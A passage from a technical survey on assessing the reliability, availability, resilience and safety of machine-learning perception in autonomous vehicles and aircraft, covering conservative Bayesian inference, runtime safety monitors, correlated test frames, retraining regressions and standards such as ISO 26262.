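The number of cells is also an obstacle. For the taxiing camera's images, splitting each pixel's range of values in half would produce about $10^{65{,}000}$ cells, almost all of them empty.

For images, Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. They estimated the operational profile in this compressed space and examined only the cells with the highest weights, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. They estimated a probability of misclassification per input (pmi) of 3.7% for the digits and 23.4% for the photographs, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. They did not calculate the variance, so these estimates have no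 confidence bounds.

The pmi was higher than the test error, unlike in the example with points in a square. These networks often misclassify an image after a small change to its pixels, a weakness that measures of local robustness describe. However, evenly spread random changes may produce images that no camera would record, and errors on those images should not count towards reliability in use.

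The later version by Dong and colleagues selects the regions to examine at random. It does provide bounds for images, but it needs a seventh assumption, that this random selection is the main source of uncertainty and that errors in the individual estimates are negligible. Training the networks to resist small changes usually lowered the pmi. For a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, such training also reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable overall.

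### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the failure-free test, Bayesian inference uses what assessors know before testing, such as how carefully the developers worked or how well similar systems have performed. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it as results come in. However, evidence rarely justifies a complete distribution. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% confident that the failure probability is below some target, but little reason to spread that 90% over the values below the target in one way rather than another.

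*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) requires only the statements the assessor can defend. Many priors are compatible with those statements, and CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a network's failure probability is at most 0.00001, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 0.0001. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.00001, where a good network is most likely to fail the test, and the other 10% just above 0.0001, where a bad network is most likely to pass. After $n$ demands without a failure, the confidence is

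$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.00001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.00001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}.$$

This reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 demands, compared with about 30,000 for the classical test. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would need about 32,700 demands.

### A monitor with two kinds of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies CBI to a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle. Whenever the planning software proposes a movement, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. An unnecessary intervention is a false alarm, and allowing a dangerous movement is a miss. Each decision counts as one demand, even if the monitor used many camera and radar readings to make it.

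If the monitor allows a movement, the outcome usually shows whether it was right. If it intervenes, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors must use recorded data, usually in a simulation, to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The study assumes that these reconstructions are always correct.

The study describes a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, all made in similar conditions, such as at city junctions with traffic lights on dry days. Two are false alarms, two are misses and the rest are correct. The observed failure rate is 0.00008, and the classical calculation, which uses only the total of four failures, gives an upper bound of about 0.00018 at 95% confidence. Salako and Muhammad asked what an assessor loses when the log doesn't record which failures were false alarms and which were misses.

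If $p$ is the probability of a false alarm and $q$ the probability of a miss, the likelihood of $k_1$ false alarms and $k_2$ misses in $n$ decisions is proportional to

$$p^{k_1}\,q^{k_2}\,(1-p-q)^{n-k_1-k_2}.$$

If the log gives only the total number of failures, $k$, this becomes $(p+q)^k(1-p-q)^{n-k}$. In both cases, the assessor starts with confidence $a$ that the monitor meets a strict development target. The assessor also believes that no monitor is perfect, and so sets a minimum either for the total failure probability or for each type of failure separately. These choices produce four theorems, and in each of them the lowest justifiable confidence has the form

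$$\frac{a\,L_{\text{good}}}{a\,L_{\text{good}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{bad}}}.$$

$L_{\text{good}}$ is the lowest likelihood of the log if the monitor meets the target, and $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the highest likelihood if the monitor is worse than the required bound.

The numerical results assume an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure probability is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ and needs 95% confidence in the bound. The minimum probability of each type of failure is $10^{-15}$. As long as the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of decisions. If the monitor fails once, after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions, confidence drops. The table shows roughly how many further decisions without a failure would restore it.

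| The assessor's minimum applies to | Failure type missing from the log | Failure type recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The total failure probability | $10^{10}$ (Theorem 1) | No number is enough (Theorem 3) |
| Each type of failure | $10^{10}$ (Theorem 2) | $10^{13}$ (Theorem 4) |

A vehicle making ten decisions per second would take more than 30,000 years to make $10^{13}$ decisions. A million vehicles driving continuously could make them in about 12 days, provided they all stayed in the same kind of conditions and somebody checked every decision.

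An assessor who knows how many times a monitor failed, but not how, can need less evidence to trust it. Suppose a monitor has a 90% probability of being good, which means that it misses a danger once in 10,000 decisions and raises a false alarm once in 100 million. Otherwise it is bad and fails once in 1,000 decisions, and half of those failures are false alarms. The monitor now makes 10,000 decisions and fails once. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor should be 99.99% confident that the monitor is good, because a good monitor would be expected to fail about once in that many decisions. If the log records "one false alarm", the assessor should be only 59% confident, because a good monitor would almost never raise one.

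CBI finds the least favourable prior for the data and statistical model that the assessor gives it, and its guarantee covers only those. It does not correct for the missing detail, so an assessor can make the most cautious choice at every step and still be overconfident. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and using the lowest. If the log of 50,000 decisions listed four failures without their types, there would be five cases, from no false alarms and four misses to four false alarms and no misses.

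Theorem 3 is too harsh to be a practical rule, since one false alarm would permanently disqualify a monitor. The assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so a single one proves the monitor bad. Theorem 4 avoids this problem, but its result depends heavily on an illustrative minimum of $10^{-15}$. Among other evidence for such a minimum, the study suggests tests in which even the best pedestrian detectors made errors. These errors support a minimum above zero, and probably one far above $10^{-15}$, which would make a single failure weaker evidence against the monitor.

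### Estimates for each situation

Logs can also omit the conditions in which failures occurred. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates a component's reliability separately in each. It then combines the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The pmi model uses the same weighted sum, but here the cells are conditions that people can name instead of tiny regions of pixel space, and the correct answers come from labelled images.

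The method uses subjective logic, which Herd and Burton also recommend for machine-learning metrics. For $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a situation, with no initial preference either way, the estimated reliability and its uncertainty are

$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations, the estimates approached the failure rates the team built in, but stayed more uncertain for rare situations. The team then tested an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Each person in an image counted as one trial, which the detector passed or failed.

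| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated reliability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure is close to the figure for clear days and doesn't reveal the problem in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, the overall reliability was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled estimate because it now reflected the situations with little data. Engineers can also use the separate estimates to decide what to do next. If reliability and uncertainty are both low, the detector needs improving, whereas high uncertainty calls for more tests. Because the data included only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, the team recommends either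 restricting use in those conditions or collecting more data.

The formula prevents extreme conclusions from very small samples. The images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, so the raw detection rate was 0%. But the estimate is 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 33% comes mostly from the starting assumption of 50%, so it is not evidence that the detector finds a third of such trucks.

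Mistakes about the situation are more worrying. If 1% of the people from clear days were wrongly assigned to fog at dawn or dusk, then by the formula above the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to 51%, while its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. An assessor would then be both more optimistic and more certain. In Herd and colleagues' own tests, small amounts of mislabelled data also visibly raised the estimate for fog. They nevertheless conclude that such mistakes mainly reduce the benefit of separate estimates and do not lead to overconfidence.

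Adding more conditions soon leaves too little data in each situation, since ten conditions with four possible values each produce more than a million situations. Within a situation, the method gives a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car. It also treats all detections as independent trials with the same failure probability. The 22 people in fog may have come from only a few images, in which case the effective sample is even smaller than 22.

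### Successive frames are not independent trials

The same objection applies with more force to video, because most frames look much like the ones before them. At 10 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If the network makes no errors on these frames, the failure-free formula appears to justify a bound of 0.0001 after a single uneventful drive.

Errors in successive frames are related but not identical, so a second frame adds some information, but less than an independent trial would. According to *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a basic way to simulate a sensor's errors over time is to predict each error from the one before, and models with a longer memory can capture longer patterns. *Failing to Learn* (2017), however, notes that detectors often find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, even when little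 has moved.

For safety, the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In experiments where an automated vehicle followed another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

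Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth. For $n$ observations in groups of $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ between members of the same group, the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) reports this correlation for 176 drone sequences, which show 22 flight paths in 8 versions each. It was 0.680 for one measure of motion and 0.826 for another, making the sequences equivalent to only about 31 and 26 independent ones, respectively. For a camera, if 30,000 frames come from 100 drives of 300 frames each, a correlation of only 0.1 within each drive reduces the effective sample size to about 970. The formula strictly applies to averages, but it suggests that a record without failures would support a bound on the failure rate of roughly 0.003 instead of 0.0001.

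One way to handle related errors in successive frames is to count a longer stretch of operation as one trial, as *SAVER* does with a whole taxi run. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, taxis for 100 metres with noise added to its camera images, and succeeds if it finishes within 1 metre of the line. Errors within a run do not need to be independent, because only the run's result is counted. Each run takes 20 seconds at 5 metres per second, so 30,000 runs take about 167 hours. This is manageable in a simulator, but on a real runway, runs on the same afternoon would share the same weather and so would not be fully independent either.

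*The missing link* (2021) still tests single frames but adds an argument about sequences. In its example, a car about to turn left repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, and therefore its speed. The safety case identifies the patterns of single-frame errors that could produce this hazard, and uses a formula to turn their probabilities into a limit on the probability of the hazardous sequence. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may cause errors in many successive frames. Assessors can therefore examine how the safety case treats dependence between errors, although somebody still has to justify the formula for each condition.

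Salako and Zhao let assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. Their statistical model has two parameters, the failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed by another (not the pmi, for which Dong and colleagues use the same letter). The probability of $n$ tests without a failure is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

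If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all $n$ of them reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability is $1-x$ however many tests there are. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests.

Salako and Zhao assigned a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and looked for the lowest justifiable confidence. As tests without a failure accumulated, confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero. Negative correlation, in which failures tend to alternate with successes, made no noticeable difference.

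A simplified version shows why a perfect record can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor fails once in 100,000 decisions and that its tests are independent. There is a 5% chance that it fails once in 1,000 with independent tests, and a 5% chance that it fails once in 1,000 with perfectly correlated tests. Confidence that the monitor is good changes as follows:

| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the monitor is good |
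|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Even a good monitor can be expected to fail about ten times in a million independent tests. If it never fails, something is probably wrong with the testing. The tests may all be easy, or whoever checks the results may be overlooking failures.

The fall to zero comes partly from the method's pessimism, because the least favourable prior links positive correlation only to bad systems, although a good system's tests could be correlated too. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall for their monitor, and suggest using such calculations to check how long the simpler model remains a good approximation. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which the two models agree much better if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. That may be reasonable for a short, carefully verified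 program, but it would be very hard to defend for a perception network.

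## Availability, maintainability and resilience

Most measures of reliability stop at the first failure. Availability, the readiness for correct service, also depends on how quickly the system comes back. If a system alternates between working and being under repair, its long-run availability is

$$A = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}},$$

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. A controller that runs for 1,000 hours on average and takes 2 hours to repair is available 99.8% of the time. Engineers often count the nines in this figure. According to Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, three nines allow 8 hours and 46 minutes of outage a year, and five nines just over 5 minutes. He credits well-managed computer systems with four nines, and essential infrastructure such as water and energy supply with at least five.

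### When a network counts as down

The availability formula assumes that someone can tell when the system is down. A perception network's failures are harder to detect than a computer crash because the network still returns an answer for every image.

A network on working hardware is available almost all the time if "up" only means producing output, however bad. The classical definition suggests that "up" means producing correct output, in which case availability per image is one minus the error rate, which the system cannot measure on board. A more useful convention is to add a monitor that withholds doubtful outputs, and to count the function as down while it does so. The system can measure this downtime, and designers can adjust it. The resulting availability figure is only meaningful alongside the share of wrong outputs that still get through.

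Suppose 1% of a network's outputs are wrong, and the monitor stops 90% of these along with 2% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Passed on | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

Wrong outputs that pass fall from 1% to 0.1% of all outputs. The system withholds 2.88% of its outputs, so its availability is 97.12%, which is below two nines (99%). More than two thirds of the withheld outputs are correct, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones.

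How much this matters depends on how the gaps are spread over time, which availability doesn't measure. For a camera that takes 10 images per second, 2.88% is about 104 seconds per hour. If the monitor withholds one image at a time, the controller can carry on with the previous estimate, but if all 104 seconds come together, the taxiing aircraft has to stop and wait.

### What monitors cost in practice

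*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off with three measures. *Safety gain* is the hazard the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains, and *availability cost* is the loss of progress on the system's mission. In the general form, analysts estimate the future safety and progress that follow from each output, so overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than overlooking one on the road. In the simplest form, every image counts equally, and the example above has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.0198. The availability cost is lower than 2.88% because it leaves out the wrong outputs, which were no use to the mission.

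In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the simple form to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second flags images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is unusual compared with the training images. The third flags unusual values inside the network. By a strict criterion, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The last column of the table follows from the published figures.

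| Monitor | Wrong, withheld | Wrong, passed on | Correct, withheld | Share of withheld images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The three monitors together roughly halve the residual hazard, to 10.5%, but they withhold 40.8% of all images. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%, which is not much worse. Only the monitor inside the network is clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to keep the network out of conditions it wasn't designed for, whether or not it would have made errors in them.

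The monitor for unusual images rejected an even larger share of images when they were artificially degraded. Under light random noise, it let no errors through but withheld 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these degradations are rare, but they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

Withholding an output is also safe only if the system can act safely without it. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one about to land has to climb away and try again. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends evaluating a monitor as part of the whole system. It describes running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the dangerous behaviour it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

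### What it means to repair a network

Maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs. Engineers usually measure it by the mean time to repair or the probability of finishing a repair within a given time. For a neural network, the work required depends on the fault. If a memory error has corrupted the weights, a technician can restore the network in minutes by reloading the original file. If the network doesn't detect people in reflective jackets, reloading doesn't help, because the original file has the same weakness. The developers have to produce a different network, which is a modification rather than a repair. Every vehicle that uses the same weights has the same weakness, so switching to a spare vehicle with those weights doesn't help either.

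The relevant time is therefore the time to a *validated* fix, which includes noticing the problem, collecting images, retraining and testing. Testing can easily take the longest. The 30,000 failure-free taxi runs needed to support a bound of one failure in 10,000 take a week in a simulator, and a bound of one in a million would take nearly two years in the same simulator.

The operator decides whether the time spent waiting for a validated fix counts as downtime. Suppose a serious weakness is found every 1,000 hours of service, and a validated fix takes 500 hours. Grounding the fleet each time gives an availability of 67%. Keeping it in service gives nearly 100%, but the vehicles then operate with a known weakness half of the time. Excluding night driving until the fix is ready would give a figure in between. Availability figures should therefore be reported together with the operator's policy.

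Developers can sometimes improve a system without changing its trained weights. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds software around existing driving models and extends that software in stages. On a benchmark of simulated routes, one model's driving score rose from 25 to 52 and another's from 22 to 47, with the sensors and all the trained models unchanged. Engineers can inspect and reverse a software change like this more easily than a change to the weights.

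### Cases that used to work

Retraining a model can introduce new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term *negative flip* for an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The reverse is a positive flip. A change in overall accuracy shows only the net effect of the two. If a network's accuracy on 10,000 images rises from 95% to 96%, the update may have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected 400 and introduced 300.

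*Forgetting*, a common measure of how much a model loses when it learns something new, has the same problem. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) shows that it equals the rate of negative flips minus the rate of positive flips. In the paper's example, two updates have the same forgetting, although one breaks 1 case in 10 and the other breaks 3 in 10.

Most published figures for robots measure forgetting. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) trained a robot model on ten tasks in sequence and measured how far the success rate on each task ended up below its earlier peak. With plain fine-tuning, the drop averaged 76.8 percentage points across all ten tasks, including the last, which the robot had no opportunity to forget. The paper's formula covers only the nine earlier tasks, for which the average is 85.3 points.

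Other training methods do far better. In *ACCRUE* (2026), forgetting was 0.529 when the robot replayed examples from earlier tasks and 0.037 with the paper's own method, and final success rose from 61% to 96%. Studies also disagree about how serious the problem is. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting after plain fine-tuning on real-world demonstrations, while *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the opposite in its title. Forgetting evidently depends on the update procedure at least as much as on the model. None of these figures measures regression after a routine vehicle update, which would probably be a much smaller change than learning a new task.

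In conventional software, engineers save time by retesting only what a change could have affected. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this relies on changes having local effects, which isn't true of autonomous systems. Retraining is an extreme case, since it can alter every weight. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) offers a more modest check for driving software. It extracts the pattern that caused a known failure and generates similar scenarios, which engineers can rerun after each update to see whether the problem is still there. This doesn't show whether the update introduced new problems.

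Improving a system's learned component can make the whole system worse. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved a simulated car's learned controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the runs with a safety monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares two of the versions in heavy traffic.

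| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth controller was safer by itself, but the crashes it still caused were harder for the monitor to prevent, so the car as a whole crashed 18% more often. These crash rates are far too high for a real car, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only to show that the effect can happen. Because it can, a single measurement of the monitor cannot simply be reused after every retraining.

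### Whether old evidence counts for a new version

If each retrained network counts as entirely new, developers can't count operating experience from earlier versions. Older standards allow credit for operating experience on strict terms. The railway standard EN 50129, as quoted in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for its two highest integrity levels, with documentation of even minor changes. A fleet of 1,000 cars in continuous use would collect the hours in six weeks, but a network retrained every three months would never reach two years.

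Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) allows partial credit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to two unknown failure probabilities, one before a change and one after. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to an automated vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Their assessor makes three statements:

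- With 80% confidence, the probability of failure per scenario in winter is at most 0.0001.
- The same holds for summer.
- With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter. (Adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.)

The assessor wants to show that the failure probability in summer is at most 0.001. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. The paper estimates that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones. The vehicle stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

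The reported confidence looks too high for the stated assumptions. A conservative result has to hold for every prior that fits the assessor's statements, and the following one fits all three:

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 70% |
| 0 | Just above 0.001 | 10% |

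With this prior, the same 200 summer and 1,000 winter scenarios give a confidence of only 84.7%. The confidence falls as failure-free winter scenarios accumulate, to 75.5% after 10,000 and below 0.1% after 100,000. This is because they make the last row more probable, in which the vehicle never fails in winter but is not good enough for summer.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, had already described this effect and proposed a way round it. They replace the third statement with a stronger one, *unconditional improvement*: whatever the old failure probability was, the new one is no higher, with probability $\phi$. This excludes the prior above. If $\epsilon$ is the failure probability in the assessor's first two statements and $p_r$ the required bound, a very long failure-free record before the change,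 followed by $n$ failure-free scenarios after it, supports a confidence of

$$\frac{\phi\,(1-\epsilon)^{n}}{\phi\,(1-\epsilon)^{n} + (1-\phi)(1-p_r)^{n}}.$$

With the numbers from the winter example, this is 90% before any summer driving and 91.5% after 200 scenarios. No amount of old evidence can take the assessor beyond $\phi$ before new testing begins. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) likewise find that old evidence helps most while there is little experience after the change.

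Unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when a change can only remove failures, as when engineers add an independent monitor whose interventions never cause accidents. Retraining can also introduce failures, because the new network may get inputs wrong that the old one got right (negative flips). Even if only 1 in 20 past updates made the network worse, a record built up on early versions is weak support for $\phi = 0.95$ on a mature one. The claim of improvement has to hold however good the old network was, and a very good network is harder to improve than a poor one.

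### Resilience, robustness and fault tolerance

Laprie defines *resilience* as the persistence of dependability in the face of changes. These changes may be functional, environmental or technological, foreseen or unforeseen, and may take seconds or years. *Robustness* is the persistence of dependability with respect to external faults. Fault tolerance is a means of achieving dependability, not an attribute of it. Laprie describes resilience as a generalisation of fault tolerance, or "change tolerance".

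If glare hits the taxiing aircraft's camera and the estimates stay accurate, the network is robust. If one of two cameras breaks and the aircraft steers by the other, it tolerates the fault. If the airport adopts a new style of marking and the aircraft still taxis correctly a month later, perhaps after retraining, the system is resilient. These categories can overlap, since fog is both an external fault for a camera and a short-term environmental change.

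### Measures based on the performance curve

A common way to measure resilience is to plot performance $P(t)$ over time, with 1 as the normal level, and calculate the area lost during a disruption:

$$L = \int \bigl(1 - P(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

Suppose performance drops to 0.4 for 10 seconds and then recovers linearly over 20 seconds. The loss is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ for the drop and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times 20 = 6$ for the recovery, or 12 performance-seconds. A drop to 0.8 for 60 seconds also loses 12. For a warehouse robot whose performance is the number of parcels it moves, the two disruptions are equally bad. For a car that needs a level of at least 0.5 to stay in its lane, the first means more than 13 seconds without adequate control, while the second is minor because performance stays above 0.5. Analysts should therefore report the lowest point and the time below a stated threshold along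 with the loss. They also have to fix an end point, because if performance never fully returns, the loss keeps growing as long as measurement continues.

In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) measured recovery in an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The disruptions included darkness and an attack that altered the images. Rimawi's model has a steady state, a disruptive state in which performance degrades, and a final state after the disruption ends. Rimawi compared the robot's internal policy with several policies for choosing recovery actions, measuring how fast the robot recovered and how steady its performance was. The evaluation consisted of four experiments on the real robot and more than 800 simulated ones for each policy.

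The added policies shortened recovery, reduced fluctuations between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and made the robot less dependent on people. A policy learned by reinforcement learning performed best. The extra computing increased carbon dioxide emissions. Repeated disruptions also caused forgetting, so performance did not always return to its previous level after a disruption ended.

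Performance in this study means the ability to work without human help. This is a sensible measure of productivity, but by this measure a robot that became wrongly confident in the dark would appear to have recovered. A safety claim would require a performance curve based on correct actions.

### Whether resilience is a new attribute

Some engineers doubt that resilience adds anything to dependability. Laprie observed that people in computing had used "resilient" for over 30 years, mostly to mean "fault tolerant", and that it had lately become a buzzword. Sceptics can also point out that the measures of resilience are familiar, since recovery time resembles time to repair and the lost area is a graded form of unavailability. They can add that an operational profile could include bad weather and new road markings from the start.

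Zhang and colleagues report the argument that resilience covers dynamic aspects of a system that other attributes do not. They treat fault tolerance as only one part of resilience, along with adaptability and recoverability.

The sceptics are mostly right about the measures, but their argument about the operational profile works only for changes that somebody foresaw well enough to assign a probability. Two networks can have the same error rate and availability today, even if one team can retrain and validate its network in a week and the other has lost its training data. Maintainability accounts for part of that difference, provided somebody measures it before the change happens. It does not cover how the aircraft behaves after the markings change but before retraining begins.

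## Safety: severity of harm and acceptable risk

When the markings on a runway change, the taxiing aircraft might stop, drift 3 metres from the line, or run off the pavement into a fuel truck. All three outcomes can count equally in a reliability figure, as interruptions of correct service, but safety depends on how much harm each one causes.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The road-vehicle standards define it as the absence of *unreasonable risk*. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would not accept it in the circumstances.

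These definitions can disagree about both mild and severe harm. A delivery robot that bruises somebody's ankle on one trip in 100 is safe in the classical sense, because nothing catastrophic happens, but few cities would accept the risk. A fleet of cars that kills one person per ten billion miles, about a hundredth of the US rate for human drivers, is unsafe if the classical definition is taken literally, although a regulator could reasonably accept the risk. Reading the classical definition probabilistically removes the disagreement about the cars but not the one about the robot.

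### Safe but useless, reliable but harmful

A car that never leaves its garage is about as safe as a car can be, but it provides no transport. Conversely, a car can always do what its specification requires and still injure people. If the specification requires the car to pull over after any collision, a car that meets this requirement will drag anyone trapped underneath. A driverless car operated by Cruise did drag a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

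A parked car is safe in a garage but a serious hazard in the fast lane of a highway. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and a network is "safe" only if its errors are unlikely to cause harm in a particular vehicle and place. If a network labels a red traffic light green, the car may drive into crossing traffic, but if it labels a green light red, the car usually waits. Dong and colleagues call the first kind of error safety-critical and treat the second as a matter of performance. They also note that the statistical reasoning is the same for reliability and safety. For safety, the assessor counts only the failures that can cause harm.

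Speed has a large effect on severity. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), assessed which crashes of automated vehicles were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. This was true of 14% of crashes when the automated vehicle was standing still, 43% at 11 to 44 miles per hour and 55% at higher speeds, although only 11 crashes were in the fastest group.

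### What the standards cover

When a car does not brake for a pedestrian, ISO 26262 applies if the cause was a malfunction, and ISO 21448 applies if it was a functional insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends both standards for components that use AI, and gives guidance on arguing that these components are safe. Salako and Muhammad point out that ISO 26262 requires evidence about individual pieces of software, including specified safety requirements and tests of each unit. Such evidence is difficult to provide for a neural network whose specification is largely a collection of images.

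ISO 26262 is currently in its second edition, published in 2018. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard because it needs less agreement.

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that may be fatal). *Exposure* runs from 1 to 4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous. *Controllability* runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means drivers or others involved could rarely prevent the harm. A lookup table converts the ratings to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and the result is the same as adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. The ratings below are illustrative.

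| Car does not brake for a pedestrian | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City car with an attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| The same car without a driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Driverless shuttle at walking pace | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |

Removing the driver raises the level even if the network stays the same.

Like other integrity levels, an ASIL is a grade, not a failure probability. Analysts can assign it before the car is built because it describes how much harm a failure could do, and therefore how rigorous and independent development and checking must be. Exposure is a kind of probability, but it concerns the traffic situation, not the failure. The standard sets a numerical target for level D of less than one safety goal violation in 100 million hours, but only for random hardware failures.

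Aviation makes a similar distinction. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. The software standard DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to the severity of the consequences if it fails. The level determines how rigorously the software must be developed, but does not give it a failure rate. Engineers and regulators developed standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262 slowly and by consensus, and Delseny and colleagues want rules for machine learning to develop in the same way. Until such rules exist, aviation has only EASA's guidance on learning assurance.

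### Principles for "safe enough"

Someone still has to decide which risks are reasonable. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use to decide this for other technologies, but each has a weakness when applied to learned components.

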